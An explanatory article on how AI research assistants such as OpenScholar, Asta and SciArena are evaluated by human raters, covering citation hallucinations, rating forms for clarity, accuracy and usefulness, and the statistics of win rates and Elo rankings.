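# Human evaluation of AI research assistants for clarity, accuracy and usefulness, and its limits as a safety measure

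## What is being judged, and why are people asked to judge it?

An AI research assistant is a program that answers scientific questions in prose, usually by searching published papers and writing a summary with citations. Researchers use these programs to get an overview of a field, a comparison of methods or the evidence behind a claim. The answers are long, and there is no answer key to check them against. Developers and independent researchers therefore use human evaluation, in which they recruit people, often scientists in the field of the question, to read a sample of answers and score them for qualities such as clarity, accuracy and usefulness.

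Asta, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is among the best-documented systems in use in 2026. Its report writer grew out of two earlier Ai2 systems, OpenScholar and Ai2 Scholar QA, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026). Elicit, a commercial system, searches more than 138 million papers, and its company advertises sentence-level citations for every claim the system generates. The publisher Elsevier launched LeapSpace in January 2026. LeapSpace draws on more than 20 million full-text articles and books, according to R&D World's *Elsevier expands LeapSpace with writing coach and Claim Radar* (2026).

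People ask these systems for much more than facts. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) released 258,935 queries that users typed into two Asta tools between February and August 2025. One user asked how often to collect mosquitoes for dengue surveillance. Another asked for a full Materials and Methods section ready to submit to a journal. Queries to the report-writing tool averaged 37 words, compared with about five on Semantic Scholar, Ai2's ordinary search engine for papers.

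### From question to cited answer

Most research assistants use retrieval-augmented generation: the program first finds passages relevant to the question, and a language model then writes an answer from them. Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*, put the process in one line:

*y*, *C* = *G*(*x*, *R*(*x*, *D*))

Here *x* is the question, *D* is the store of papers, and *R* is the retriever that picks passages from the store. The language model *G* turns the question and the passages into a text *y* with a set of citations *C*. Each citation should point to a retrieved passage.

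*Ai2 Scholar QA* (Singh, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a working system. A language model rewrites the question in two forms, one for a keyword search of over 100 million abstracts and one for a search of 285.6 million short passages from 11.7 million full papers. The passage search ranks results by a weighted sum of closeness in meaning (0.6) and shared words (0.4). Up to 256 passages and 20 abstracts then go to another model, which processes the question together with each passage and keeps the best 50. A language model copies out the relevant sentences, drafts an outline, sorts the quotes under its headings and writes the report one section at a time. Clicking on a citation opens a card with the paper's title and, in many cases, the excerpt the claim is based on. The process took two and a half minutes on average and cost about 50 cents.

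OpenScholar adds a round of self-correction. The model writes up to three comments on its own draft, fetches more papers if a comment requires them, and revises. It then looks for claims that need a citation but lack one, and adds a passage as the source. Because the model wrote these claims before attaching sources to them, there is reason to check carefully whether the two match.

In *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System*, Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa (2026) asked Asta ten questions about the measurement of science and repeated them four days later. Asta's reports in the second round ran from 1,500 to 3,716 words and contained an average of 73.7 in-text citations to 27.3 papers. Checking such a report in full would mean comparing dozens of statements with their sources.

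### Three kinds of hallucination in one answer

Hallucination is plausible content that is false, invented or unsupported by the source given for it. An example from the OpenScholar material shows the differences. A scientist answered a question about ways to cool the centre-of-mass motion of levitated nanoparticles, that is, to damp the movement of a tiny suspended particle. The answer was written as a model of what an assistant should produce. It begins with feedback cooling, the most common method, which relies on measuring the particle's position in real time, and cites "Millikelvin cooling of an optically trapped microsphere in vacuum". It then describes an alternative, in which the particle sits in an optical cavity and cools by coherent scattering, and cites "Cavity Cooling of a Levitated Nanosphere by Coherent Scattering".

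Suppose an assistant had written the same sentence on feedback cooling but supported it with a fabricated citation, "Acoustic Feedback Cooling of Levitated Nanodiamonds in Helium". The sentence would still be true, but a reader who looked for the paper would find nothing. Language models without retrieval used to fabricate citations most of the time. When Asai and colleagues checked the references that GPT-4o produced from memory in 2024, 78.7 per cent of the computer science papers and 94.8 per cent of the biomedicine papers did not exist. OpenScholar's own small model, which cites from retrieved passages, invented none in the same test.

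Newer general chatbots do better, though the evidence comes from medical literature searches and not from research assistants in the narrow sense. In *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a test on cardiology topics, no tool invented a reference in lists of up to ten. When the testers asked for longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17 per cent), all beyond the eleventh place. The testers did not count a reference as invented if it had small errors in the title or author names but they could still find the article. Results were worse in *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, where every chat tool but one returned references to papers that do not exist.

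If the assistant had attached the millikelvin paper to the sentence on coherent scattering, the sentence would have become an unsupported claim. The paper exists and the sentence is true, but the scientist cited that paper for feedback cooling, a different method. Retrieval gives much less protection here, because the error arises when the model joins a sentence to a source, and both may be sound on their own. A user of Ai2 Scholar QA had to open the source to catch a real case, and complained that the first citation was about rabbits obtaining cholesterol from their diet, "not rats".

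The example answer could also contain an error with no citation attached. Suppose it had ended by saying that feedback cooling works without measuring where the particle is. That is false, because the method depends on that measurement, but the reader would have no citation to follow. Singh and colleagues allowed uncited statements for understandable reasons. They first restricted the system to quotes from retrieved papers, but when the papers were a poor match, it discussed the quotes and failed to answer the question. Over 30 per cent of the questions in their benchmark also called for background that no one had explicitly asked for. They therefore let the model write from memory where retrieval fell short and told it to mark such text "LLM Memory", a label that shows where the text came from but gives readers no source to check it against.

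In *A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments*, Spencer (2026) identifies nearly the same dangers for literature summaries. A summary may include a study that does not exist, credit a finding to the wrong source, or reflect the model's training data instead of the retrieved papers.

### Faithful and true

A statement is faithful when it reports its source correctly, and true when it matches the world. The sentence on coherent scattering that cites the wrong paper is true but unfaithful. A summary can also be faithful but false, if it accurately reports a paper that is wrong. In *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, a review of medical summarization, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) point out that health records can contain conflicting or incorrect information, and a summary that keeps strictly to such a record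 will repeat the error. The rating forms they reviewed tend to have separate questions on whether the content follows from the source, whether the text keeps the source's degree of confidence, and how good the evidence is, including whether it contradicts scientific consensus.

Citation checks usually assess only faithfulness. Singh and colleagues had a language model compare each claim with its reference and label it attributable, contradictory or extrapolatory (the reference doesn't give enough information to judge the claim). All three labels describe how a sentence relates to an excerpt, so an answer could earn "attributable" throughout and still be wrong if it rested on weak papers. One Scholar QA user raised a similar concern, praising a report's structure but objecting that its articles did not come from top journals.

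### Why word overlap gave way to people

A program can mark answers to yes-or-no questions. For years, developers scored longer answers by measuring their word overlap with a reference answer written by an expert. ROUGE-L, a common score of this type, is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

The nanoparticle example shows how counting shared words can go wrong. If the expert's reference answer is "the most commonly used cooling method is feedback cooling", an assistant that wrote "the most commonly used cooling method is cavity cooling" would match eight of its nine words but contradict the expert. An assistant that wrote "researchers usually slow the particle by tracking its position and pushing back" would be right but share only the word "the" with the reference.

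Comparing an answer with a single reference text is even harder when answers are long, because they can differ in order, emphasis and choice of papers and still be good. Even the same system can produce very different answers to one question. When Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa asked Asta twice about schools of thought in research evaluation, its first report was 1,792 words and its second was 3,716, so no single reference text could be the right standard for both.

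Asai and colleagues' results show this effect. They used ROUGE-L, an overlap score, to grade GPT-4o's answers to a set of questions about single papers. When they gave the model retrieved passages to work from, its ROUGE-L score fell from 21.2 to 18.3, while its citation accuracy score rose from 0 to 53.6 out of 100. ROUGE-L does not measure whether answers have usable sources, so it could not reflect that improvement. The two scores do not show whether the answers were also better in other ways.

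*An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) cites further evidence from earlier work that automatic scores can differ from human judgement. Scores that compare meanings instead of words agree only moderately with human judgement. On questions about COVID-19 abstracts, word-overlap scores favoured a version of a system that human raters disliked. Xu and colleagues found no automatic score that predicted which long answers people preferred.

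Their own work includes an example of what a knowledgeable reader can notice. A scientist asked how a team had tested a microphone array before putting it into service. A model developer marked the answer as lacking detail. The scientist saw that it left out the primary test, which had taught the team the most, and put the tests in the wrong order.

Croxford and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard for assessing text from language models. Because it is slow and expensive, developers increasingly use AI judges, which are language models that score answers in place of people. Developers still check these judges against human ratings, so human ratings remain the standard even where people do little of the scoring.

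### Two traditions of evaluation

Evaluators can ask different questions about the same answer. Martin-Boyle and colleagues use Rodriguez and Boyd-Graber's distinction between two traditions of evaluation. Evaluators in the Manchester tradition, named after the place where Alan Turing worked on machine intelligence, probe what a system can do, with experts setting hard questions to find the limits of its apparent understanding. Evaluators in the Cranfield tradition, named after the place where Cyril Cleverdon tested library indexes, judge whether an answer meets the needs of a person looking for information, often using a collection of test questions that others can reuse.

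Martin-Boyle and colleagues place themselves on the Manchester side. Their scientists asked about papers they had written, so they knew the right answers and could spot subtle errors, but they didn't need the information. The user who complained about rabbits and rats was in the Cranfield position, with a real question and presumably no answer already in hand to check the report against.

Many evaluations mix tests of ability with questions about need. In the OpenScholar study, experts tested the system's ability by comparing its answers with those of other scientists, and they also rated how useful each answer was. Asai and colleagues sensibly guarded against bias by making sure that nobody rated answers to their own questions, but this meant that the people judging usefulness were estimating what someone else would find useful. The person best able to detect an error is seldom the person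 who depends on the answer, and what a rating means depends on which of them gave it.

### Ratings as a safety measure

A wrong answer can send a researcher after a false lead or into a badly designed experiment. Human ratings can help keep such answers from people who would rely on them, because developers can release a new version only if it does well enough with raters. Singh and colleagues used blind comparisons among themselves to choose between two language models for the public version of Scholar QA. They preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet to its predecessor in 17 of 18 comparisons and put it into production. They were choosing for quality, but a safety check before release would work the same way.

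Developers can also use ratings in training, so that the model learns from answers that scored well. For OpenScholar, Asai and colleagues generated practice answers and kept only those that scored at least 4.5 out of 5 both for organization and for factual precision and citation accuracy. A language model gave these scores, but human ratings can be used in the same way.

After an AI research assistant is released, its developers can use ratings to monitor it. Scholar QA's users can press thumbs up or thumbs down and leave a comment. In the first nine weeks, they asked 30,200 questions and cast 2,433 votes, 85 per cent of which were positive. Singh and colleagues read 383 neutral or negative comments by hand and found that incorrect or missing references were the second most common complaint, after requests for more detail. In the larger Asta log, Haddad and colleagues found thumbs up or down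 votes on fewer than 2 per cent of reports. They used clicks on links to papers as their main measure of user satisfaction, because clicks were better than votes at predicting which users would return.

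## How is a human evaluation of research answers carried out?

Few users vote on the answers they get, so developers who want to compare systems usually organize a study. They collect questions, have each system answer them, and recruit people to judge the answers. A prominent example is the human study in *OpenScholar*, which appeared as a preprint in 2024 and in *Nature* in February 2026. Sixteen scientists compared the system's answers with answers written by other scientists. The raters preferred the answers from OpenScholar-8B, a version built on a small language model with 8 billion parameters, 51 per cent of the time. The meaning of that figure depends on choices about questions, raters, rating forms and calculations, and other research groups have chosen differently.

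### Questions and raters

Asai and colleagues recruited twelve doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, each with at least three years of research experience, to write 108 questions in computer science, physics and biomedicine that they wanted answered. The writers then answered their own questions. They could use Google Scholar and similar search tools but no language models, and they had to copy out the passage that supported each citation. An answer took 56 minutes on average and came to about 290 words with six citations.

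*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik et al., 2026) surveyed twelve benchmarks for long research answers whose makers had compared automatic scores with human judgement. Only two used questions from real users, while three used synthetic ones. Real questions are closest to actual use, but the person who asked is seldom available to judge the answer. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) avoided this problem with an open voting site, where researchers ask their own questions, read two answers side by side and vote for the better one.

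The sixteen raters in the OpenScholar study had the same qualifications as the question writers, and twelve of them had written answers themselves. Asai and colleagues tried to match raters to topics but acknowledge that raters may have missed finer differences outside their immediate area. Hwang and colleagues varied how close raters were to the topic. Their five raters, hired through the freelance platform Upwork, judged some questions assigned at random, some they had chosen and some they had written. In the other eleven benchmarks in the survey, raters were only assigned questions at random.

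### What the raters see

Evaluators usually hide the source of an answer, because a rater who knows that it came from a machine or a particular company may judge it by its source instead of its text. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters compared pairs of research reports from anonymized systems.

Raters can sometimes recognise an AI's answer even when its name is hidden. Raters in the OpenScholar study called the two answers A and B in their comments, so the form apparently did not show who had written each one. But the version of OpenScholar that used OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 716 words on average, more than twice as many as the experts. Its answer to the question about cooling levitated nanoparticles also put the names of the methods in bold, while the scientist wrote plain paragraphs. A rater would soon have learned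 to tell the two apart. Asai and colleagues deliberately left the texts unedited, though they mention that Si and colleagues, in a study from the same period, used a language model to put human texts into a uniform style.

Zhao and colleagues went further because earlier studies had found that formatting can sway votes. They instruct every model on their site to write plain text without bold type or bullet points, and a language model then cleans up any remaining formatting. This makes the comparison of content fairer, but it also removes formatting that readers of a finished product would see and might find helpful.

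### Scores, preferences and time

With a rating scale, raters score each answer separately on each quality. With pairwise preference, they only say which of two answers is better. Hwang and colleagues give the usual reasons for preferring pairwise comparison: raters do not have to apply precise definitions, they can notice small differences, and it is hard to give an answer an absolute score when no single correct answer exists. Half of the benchmarks in their survey used preference rankings. The drawback is that a preference does not show whether the better answer was good.

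The OpenScholar raters did both. They saw a question, an expert's answer and a model's answer, and scored each answer from 1 to 5 on three qualities:

- Organization ran from no clear structure to a flawless one without contradictions or needless repetition.
- Coverage combined the range of papers and viewpoints with the amount of detail.
- Relevance ran from an answer that strays far from the question to one that stays on it throughout.

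On the nanoparticle question, the expert's answer got 5 for organization, 5 for relevance and 4 for coverage. The answer from OpenScholar with GPT-4o got 5, 4 and 5.

Raters also scored usefulness from 1 to 5. A 3 meant the answer had pointed the rater to two or three helpful new papers, which the rater would still have to read. A 5 meant the rater could "fully trust the answer" and saw no need to check details. Asai and colleagues counted scores of 4 and 5 as "useful". Finally, the rater chose the better answer or declared a tie, and could add an explanation.

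Evaluations differ in the choices they give raters. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, the 16 raters had to choose between two reports and could not declare a tie. They considered four dimensions but were not told how to weight them, because the designers wanted to record how people trade one quality against another. Hwang and colleagues had raters read three reports and award gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed.

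The time raters spend varies even more. In the OpenScholar study, one comparison took five minutes on average. An expert's answer and one from the GPT-4o version together ran to about 1,000 words, which takes roughly four minutes to read at an ordinary 250 words a minute. That leaves almost no time to open any of the 16 or so papers the two answers cited. Hwang and colleagues' raters spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set of three reports. At an average wage of 31 dollars an hour, each ranking cost about 25 dollars.

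A rater may not check the sources even with 50 minutes, so Hwang and colleagues made checking them a separate task. The rater picked five to eight claims central to a report, read the evidence the system had supplied for them, and recorded whether it supported each claim fully or partly. This is the only procedure described here in which raters had to look at the evidence. It covers only a small sample of each report, since a long report can contain dozens of citations.

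### The OpenScholar results

Asai and colleagues ran GPT-4o without retrieved papers and the two versions of OpenScholar on the 108 questions. The figures in brackets are differences from the results for the expert answers, which raters saw alongside the systems' answers.

| | GPT-4o alone | OpenScholar-8B | OpenScholar with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater preferred the model's answer | 31.9% | 50.8% | 70.0% |
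| Tie | 13.8% | 12.3% | 6.8% |
| Rater preferred the expert's answer | 54.2% | 36.9% | 23.2% |
| Organization (1–5) | 4.63 (+0.4) | 3.82 (−0.3) | 4.47 (+0.8) |
| Coverage (1–5) | 4.06 (−0.2) | 4.30 (+0.7) | 4.38 (+0.9) |
| Relevance (1–5) | 4.50 (−0.1) | 4.00 (−0.4) | 4.30 (0.0) |
| Useful (score of 4 or 5) | 69.7% (−13.9) | 72.1% (+8.7) | 80.0% (+22.5) |
| Average length in words | 281 | 579 | 716 |

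Raters found that OpenScholar-8B's answers had better coverage than the experts' but were less well organized and less relevant. They still preferred OpenScholar-8B's answers more often than not. The researchers read 59 of the raters' explanations and found that raters mentioned coverage in 29 per cent of them, relevance in 23 per cent, organization in 12 per cent and citations in 9 per cent.

The expert answers' scores can also be calculated from the figures in brackets. Raters found about 84 per cent of the expert answers useful when compared with GPT-4o's, 63 per cent when compared with OpenScholar-8B's and 58 per cent when compared with OpenScholar with GPT-4o's. All three systems answered the same 108 questions, so the expert answers should have been the same too. Different raters may account for part of the drop, since one to three people judged each item, depending on who was available.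 But it looks as if raters found an expert's 290-word answer less useful beside a long and thorough one. If so, ratings also depend on what the rater has just read.

Length could also explain why raters liked OpenScholar. Asai and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o shorten OpenScholar's answers to 50 of the questions, to an average of 333 words. Raters preferred the short version to the expert's answer, or called a tie, in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 76.8 per cent (70.0 plus 6.8) for the full-length answers. Cutting more than half the words therefore made little difference. This is evidence against length as the main explanation, though a shortened answer may still cover more papers than an expert would find in an hour.

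### What the raters did not judge

None of the forms had a score for correctness, and neither a person nor a program scored it on the 108 questions that the sixteen scientists saw. The researchers measured correctness automatically, using other questions. For long answers, they used 100 computer science questions, and a language model checked each answer against key points listed by experts. Those points made up 60 per cent of the score, and general qualities such as length, expertise and citations made up the other 40 per cent.

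A program did check the citations on those questions by comparing each sentence with the passages cited for it. It calculated citation precision, the share of citations that support their claim, and citation recall, the share of claims that their citations fully support. The expert answers scored 44 per cent for precision and 42 per cent for recall, and OpenScholar-8B scored about the same, at 43 per cent for both. Raters preferred OpenScholar with GPT-4o to the experts 70 per cent of the time, but its citations were somewhat weaker than theirs, at 38 per cent for precision and 37 per cent for recall. All of these figures are probably too low, because the program did not count a citation that appeared in the sentence next to the one it supported.

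Accounts of the *Nature* version describe the same split between human and automatic scoring. The University of Washington, where part of the team works, reports the same sixteen scientists and the same preference figures, with accuracy, writing quality and relevance scored automatically. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Computer science* (2026), lists correctness separately, with gains of 6.1 per cent over GPT-4o and 5.5 per cent over PaperQA2, another literature assistant. The preprint gave these gains as 5 and 7 per cent. For the human study, the press release describes OpenScholar's answers as "more helpful" than the experts' around 50 to 70 per cent of the time, which is closer to what the raters judged than "more accurate" would have been.

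The 51 per cent therefore does not show that OpenScholar-8B is as accurate as an expert, or that 51 per cent of its answers are right. In their discussion of limitations, Asai and colleagues say that raters may have paid more attention to writing quality than to factual correctness or citations. The experts' answers were also a fairly modest standard, since one person wrote each in about an hour.

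### How certain is a win rate?

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one system's answer. OpenScholar-8B's win rate of 51 per cent against experts counts ties as losses. For the same judgements, the rate is 57 per cent if each tie counts as half a win for each side, 58 per cent if ties are left out, and 63 per cent if ties count as wins. With 12.3 per cent ties, two equally good sides would each win about 44 per cent of comparisons, so OpenScholar-8B was further ahead than "51 per cent" suggests.

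The next problem is chance, because another sample of questions and raters would have given a somewhat different result. For a win rate *p* from *n* independent judgements, the usual approximate 95 per cent interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For 51 per cent of 108 judgements, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.51 × 0.49/108), or about 9 percentage points, so the interval runs from 42 to 60 per cent.

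The real number of judgements was probably not 108. Asai and colleagues do not give the number of comparisons for each system. They say only that one to three raters judged each item and that the study produced more than 400 "fine-grained" evaluations. If every judgement counted equally, 108 of them could not produce a win rate of 50.8 per cent, because 54 wins would be 50.0 per cent and 55 would be 50.9. The published split of wins, ties and losses fits 65, 122 or 130 judgements. Both 65 and 130 are plausible, because 400 evaluations spread over three systems would be about 133 comparisons each if an evaluation was a whole comparison, and about half that if it was a score for a single answer. The margin of error is 9 points with 130 judgements and 12 points with 65, and the wider margin gives an interval from 39 to 63 per cent.

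To find out whether OpenScholar-8B really beat the experts, it is better to compare wins with losses. Its lead was 13.9 points (50.8 minus 36.9). If *w* is the share of wins and *l* the share of losses, the margin for such a lead is

1.96 × √((*w* + *l* − (*w* − *l*)²)/*n*)

That comes to 16 points with 130 judgements and 22 points with 65, so in either case the lead could be due to chance. A lead of this size would need about 170 independent judgements to exceed its margin. The GPT-4o version's lead is much less likely to be due to chance, because it was 46.8 points and its margin would be about 20 points even with only 65 judgements.

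These calculations assume that the judgements are independent, but two raters' judgements of the same pair of answers are not. If *m* raters judge each question and their judgements have a correlation of *ρ*, then *N* judgements are equivalent to only *N*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. If three raters had judged all 108 questions and the correlation was 0.5, their 324 judgements would be equivalent to 162 independent ones. Extra raters help show how far people agree, but an evaluator who wants a more precise win rate should spend the money on new questions instead.

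### Three raters or thousands of votes

Many studies are smaller than OpenScholar's. In *SciRAG*, Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a system of the same name with three raters who had at least a master's degree in computer science. The researchers drew 30 questions at random from OpenScholar's computer science set and had SciRAG, OpenScholar and PaperQA2 answer them. Each rater scored every answer from 1 to 5 for relevance, coverage, organization and usefulness, on a form modelled on OpenScholar's. The researchers averaged the three raters' scores for each quality, then averaged the four qualities with equal weight.

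SciRAG scored highest overall with 3.75, followed by OpenScholar with 3.55 and PaperQA2 with 3.10. It led OpenScholar by 0.49 points on coverage, 0.37 on usefulness and 0.08 on organization, but trailed it by 0.14 on relevance. Ding and colleagues think SciRAG lost points on relevance because its answers often include background that raters may have seen as off the question. The overall score weights the four criteria equally, so a user who cared most about relevance would have ranked OpenScholar above SciRAG.

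The paper doesn't report how much the scores varied from question to question. If the difference between two systems had a standard deviation of one point across the 30 questions, the margin of error would be 1.96/√30, or 0.36 points. SciRAG's lead over OpenScholar would exceed that margin on coverage and barely exceed it on usefulness, while the differences in organization and relevance would fall within it. SciRAG's lead of 1.38 points over PaperQA2 on coverage would be well outside it. A test of this size can reveal big differences between systems, at least in one field and by the standards of three people. Ding and colleagues list the small number of raters as a limitation.

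As in the OpenScholar study, the raters did not score accuracy. On the full set of 100 computer science questions, SciRAG's automatic correctness score was 69.0, compared with 57.7 for OpenScholar with GPT-4o. SciRAG scored lower than OpenScholar on the combined measure of citation precision and recall, at 34.0 against 39.5.

In SciArena, by Zhao and colleagues, voters compare two answers to the same question. The first voters were 102 researchers from the natural sciences, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. Each had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour of training before voting. Anyone can now vote, but the ranking excludes users whose voting patterns look anomalous. By 11 January 2026, SciArena had collected 20,832 votes on 47 language models. Voters preferred the first answer 9,107 times and the second 9,392 times, declared a tie 1,746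 times, and marked both answers as bad 587 times.

Open voting brings in far more questions and topics than a panel could, but the organizers know less about who is judging and how carefully. Three of the researchers reviewed 150 votes from the public phase. They could not assess 17 because they did not know the subject, and they considered 12 of the remaining 133 wrong.

SciArena also tests only the language model, not a complete research assistant. The site searches for papers once and gives the same 30 passages to both models. Votes can therefore show which model writes the better answer from given passages, but not which company's product finds the better papers. Zhao and colleagues could not include the Deep Research tools from OpenAI and Google because the tools had daily usage limits and no interface that a program could call.

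### From votes to a ranking

With 47 models there are 1,081 possible pairs, and many of them will have few votes or none. A simple win rate would also be unfair to a model that happened to meet strong opponents. Zhao and colleagues deal with both problems by using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that gives each system one number for its strength. If system A has strength *a* and system B has strength *b*, the probability that a rater prefers A is

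P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

The probability that A wins a vote is one half when the strengths are equal, and it rises towards 1 as A's lead grows. A computer searches for the strengths that make the observed votes most probable.

With only two systems, the calculation can be done by hand. If each tie counts as half a win for each side, OpenScholar-8B wins 57 per cent of its comparisons with the human experts, and the experts win 43 per cent. The difference in strength is the natural logarithm of the ratio of these percentages, ln(57/43), or 0.28. If the experts' strength is set at 0, OpenScholar-8B's is 0.28, and putting that number back into the formula gives 57 per cent again.

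So far the model has only restated the win rate, but with a third system it can predict the result of a comparison that the OpenScholar study did not include. OpenScholar with GPT-4o won 73.4 per cent of its comparisons with the experts on the same count, which gives it a strength of 1.02. Its lead over OpenScholar-8B is therefore 0.74, and the formula predicts that raters would prefer it to OpenScholar-8B about 68 per cent of the time. The prediction is sound only if one number can sum up each system. It could fail if, for example, raters reward coverage when they compare a long answer with a short one but look for something else when both are long.

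Zhao and colleagues treat ties in the same way. They enter every vote twice and count a tie once as a win for each side. They can also add a term for an answer's length or number of citations to estimate how much such features sway voters, separately from the model's strength. To measure uncertainty, they randomly draw a new sample from the original votes, allowing repeats, and recalculate all the strengths. They do this 100 times and use the spread of results to calculate an interval for each model.

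They publish the strengths as Elo scores, a scale also used in chess. In January 2026, OpenAI's o3 ranked first with 1,151 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 with 1,126. On the usual Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so o3's 25-point lead means voters would prefer it to Claude about 54 per cent of the time. Claude had taken part in only 341 comparisons, which gives a win rate near one half a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The votes therefore don't establish which of the two should rank first. Llama 4 Scout came last with 830 points. The gap between it and o3 corresponds to a win rate of 86 per cent for o3 and is far too large to be due to chance.

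Elo scores are relative, because adding 100 points to every model's score would leave all the predicted win rates unchanged. If all 47 models got worse by the same amount, the table could look the same. SciArena's users judged the answers in absolute terms only in the 587 votes for "both bad".

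## What do clarity, accuracy and usefulness mean on a rating form?

The OpenScholar form didn't include accuracy. Other evaluators ask raters about it, but they may mean different things by the word. To understand a 4 for accuracy, a reader needs the wording the raters saw and some idea of what they could check.

*Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2023) includes an unusually detailed rating form. Raters used it to judge short chatbot answers to 300 questions about climate change, but it covers most of the qualities that matter in longer research answers. Four of its eight statements are about how the answer is written ("presentation"), and four are about how well it represents scientific knowledge ("epistemological quality"). Raters scored their agreement with each statement from 1 (complete disagreement) to 5 (complete agreement), or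 answered "I don't know". Anyone who chose 1 or 2 also had to name the fault.

The table gives the statements and the average scores for GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in autumn 2023. GPT-4 also wrote critiques of each answer, which one group of raters saw and another did not.

| Quality | Statement that raters judged | GPT-4, raters with critiques | GPT-4, raters without critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | "The information is presented well (for a general audience)." | 4.35 | 4.45 |
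| Clarity | "The answer is clear and easy to understand." | 4.34 | 4.57 |
| Language | "The language in the answer does not contain mistakes." | 4.38 | 4.74 |
| Tone | "The tone of the answer is neutral and unbiased." | 3.26 | 4.35 |
| Accuracy | "The answer is accurate." | 3.67 | 4.49 |
| Specificity | The answer covers only what the question asks for | 3.13 | 4.41 |
| Completeness | "The answer addresses everything the question asks for." | 2.61 | 4.32 |
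| Uncertainty | "The answer appropriately conveys the uncertainty involved." | 2.21 | 3.38 |

### Clarity

Bulian and colleagues listed three main faults under clarity: sentences that are too long, language that is too technical, and numbers or formulae that are hard to understand. In *There are significant differences among artificial intelligence large language models*, Álvarez-Martínez, Esteban and colleagues (2025) had 16 experts from 14 institutions grade five chatbots' answers to questions about extracting useful compounds from agricultural byproducts. They defined clarity as ease of understanding and logical structure.

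A rater can judge all of this without opening a source, but needs to have a reader in mind. Bulian and colleagues were thinking of the general public, so they counted technical language as a fault. A physicist reading about levitated nanoparticles would expect the term "coherent scattering" and might find an answer less clear without it.

An answer may also be clear because it leaves things out. In *AquiLLM* (Boscoe, Saikrishnan and colleagues, 2026), astronomers tested a system of the same name that answers questions from a research group's own documents. Its explanations of basic concepts were accessible but tended to overgeneralize. Removing a condition from a finding makes it easier to read, so a rater who scored only clarity would count the change as an improvement.

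### Accuracy

Under Bulian and colleagues' instructions, an accurate answer does not take findings out of context, contradict itself, rely on anecdotes or misuse scientific terms. A careful reader can spot a contradiction unaided, but spotting the other faults usually requires knowing the subject or checking the sources.

The 32 raters had at least an undergraduate degree in a field related to climate and had passed an admission test. The researchers allowed them to look something up quickly but asked them to choose "I don't know" if that was not enough. A high accuracy score from this study therefore means that educated readers noticed little wrong, though they may not have checked every statement.

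Evaluators can also give raters a reference answer to compare with. The five astronomers in the AquiLLM study agreed on reference answers to ten questions about their own field. In one answer, the system reported that two models that predict redshift (used to estimate how far away galaxies are) differed in bias by a factor of 2.4, when the source supported a factor of 1.2. Both numbers look plausible, so a reader without the source or a reference answer would have had little reason to object.

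People who test a system informally often ask it about things they already know. *From Queries to Criteria* (Hyk, McCormick and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of a literature bot in a chat workspace at the Space Telescope Science Institute, which operates space telescopes for NASA. In four weeks, 35 participants sent the bot 368 questions, and the researchers interviewed 11 of them afterwards. Nine of the 11 had asked about things they knew, mainly in their own specialty.

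The participants could also vote on answers. On questions about a specific fact, 31 per cent of the bot's answers got more thumbs up than thumbs down, and 28 per cent got more thumbs down than up. On requests for a broad description, the figures were 52 and 6 per cent. The bot may have been better at broad descriptions, but these also contain fewer statements that a reader can recognise as false at a glance. The votes are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

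An accuracy score also doesn't show how serious an error is. A wrong publication year and a reversed finding are both inaccuracies, and Bulian and colleagues' form has no rule for weighing one false statement against many true ones. That matters less for their answers of three to five sentences than for a report with 70 citations. One rater might give such a report a 4 because nearly everything in it is right, while another might give it a 2 because the one error is in the main conclusion.

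### Usefulness

An accurate answer can still be useless. One astronomer told Hyk and colleagues, "I'm pretty sure this answer is accurate, but doesn't really tell you anything." Others called such answers "generic".

Users disagreed about what would have helped them. One complained that the bot cited obscure papers that shared some words with the question but were not good references. Another was pleased to find unfamiliar papers. A third hardly used the bot after realizing it saved no work. Users also rated the answers given to more recent graduates more positively, but these graduates asked somewhat different questions, so career stage may not be the reason.

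Usefulness also depends on whether the system interprets the question correctly. Someone asked the bot for the typical radius of a cluster with a mass of 10¹⁵ suns. An astronomer would know that a cluster that heavy is a galaxy cluster, not a star cluster, but the bot did not answer until users spelled this out. A rater from outside astronomy might have thought the request for more detail was reasonable.

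A usefulness question should specify a reader and a task. OpenScholar's scale mixed finding papers to read with getting an answer that needs no checking. An expert looking for unfamiliar papers might be fully satisfied with an answer that nobody should trust unchecked. Bulian and colleagues left usefulness out, which meant their raters didn't have to guess what someone else needed.

Raters also score usefulness before they have used the answer. A false lead can seem very useful until an experiment based on it fails. The experts in Álvarez-Martínez and colleagues' study became more positive about AI after grading the chatbots, and the number who considered it extremely useful rose from two to four out of 16. The study did not test whether the answers improved their research.

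### Completeness, relevance, citations and uncertainty

To score completeness, a rater has to have in mind what a good answer would contain and notice what is missing. Bulian and colleagues' raters marked GPT-4's answers as lacking detail in 61 per cent of their ratings, partly because the researchers had asked for only three or four sentences.

Background that makes an answer more complete can lower its relevance score, as may have happened with SciRAG. An answer can also be accurate without being relevant. In Álvarez-Martínez and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's grade dropped sharply on a question that asked for a case study of one successfully extracted compound. The chatbot had summarized key points from the literature without giving an example, and every sentence in such a summary could be correct.

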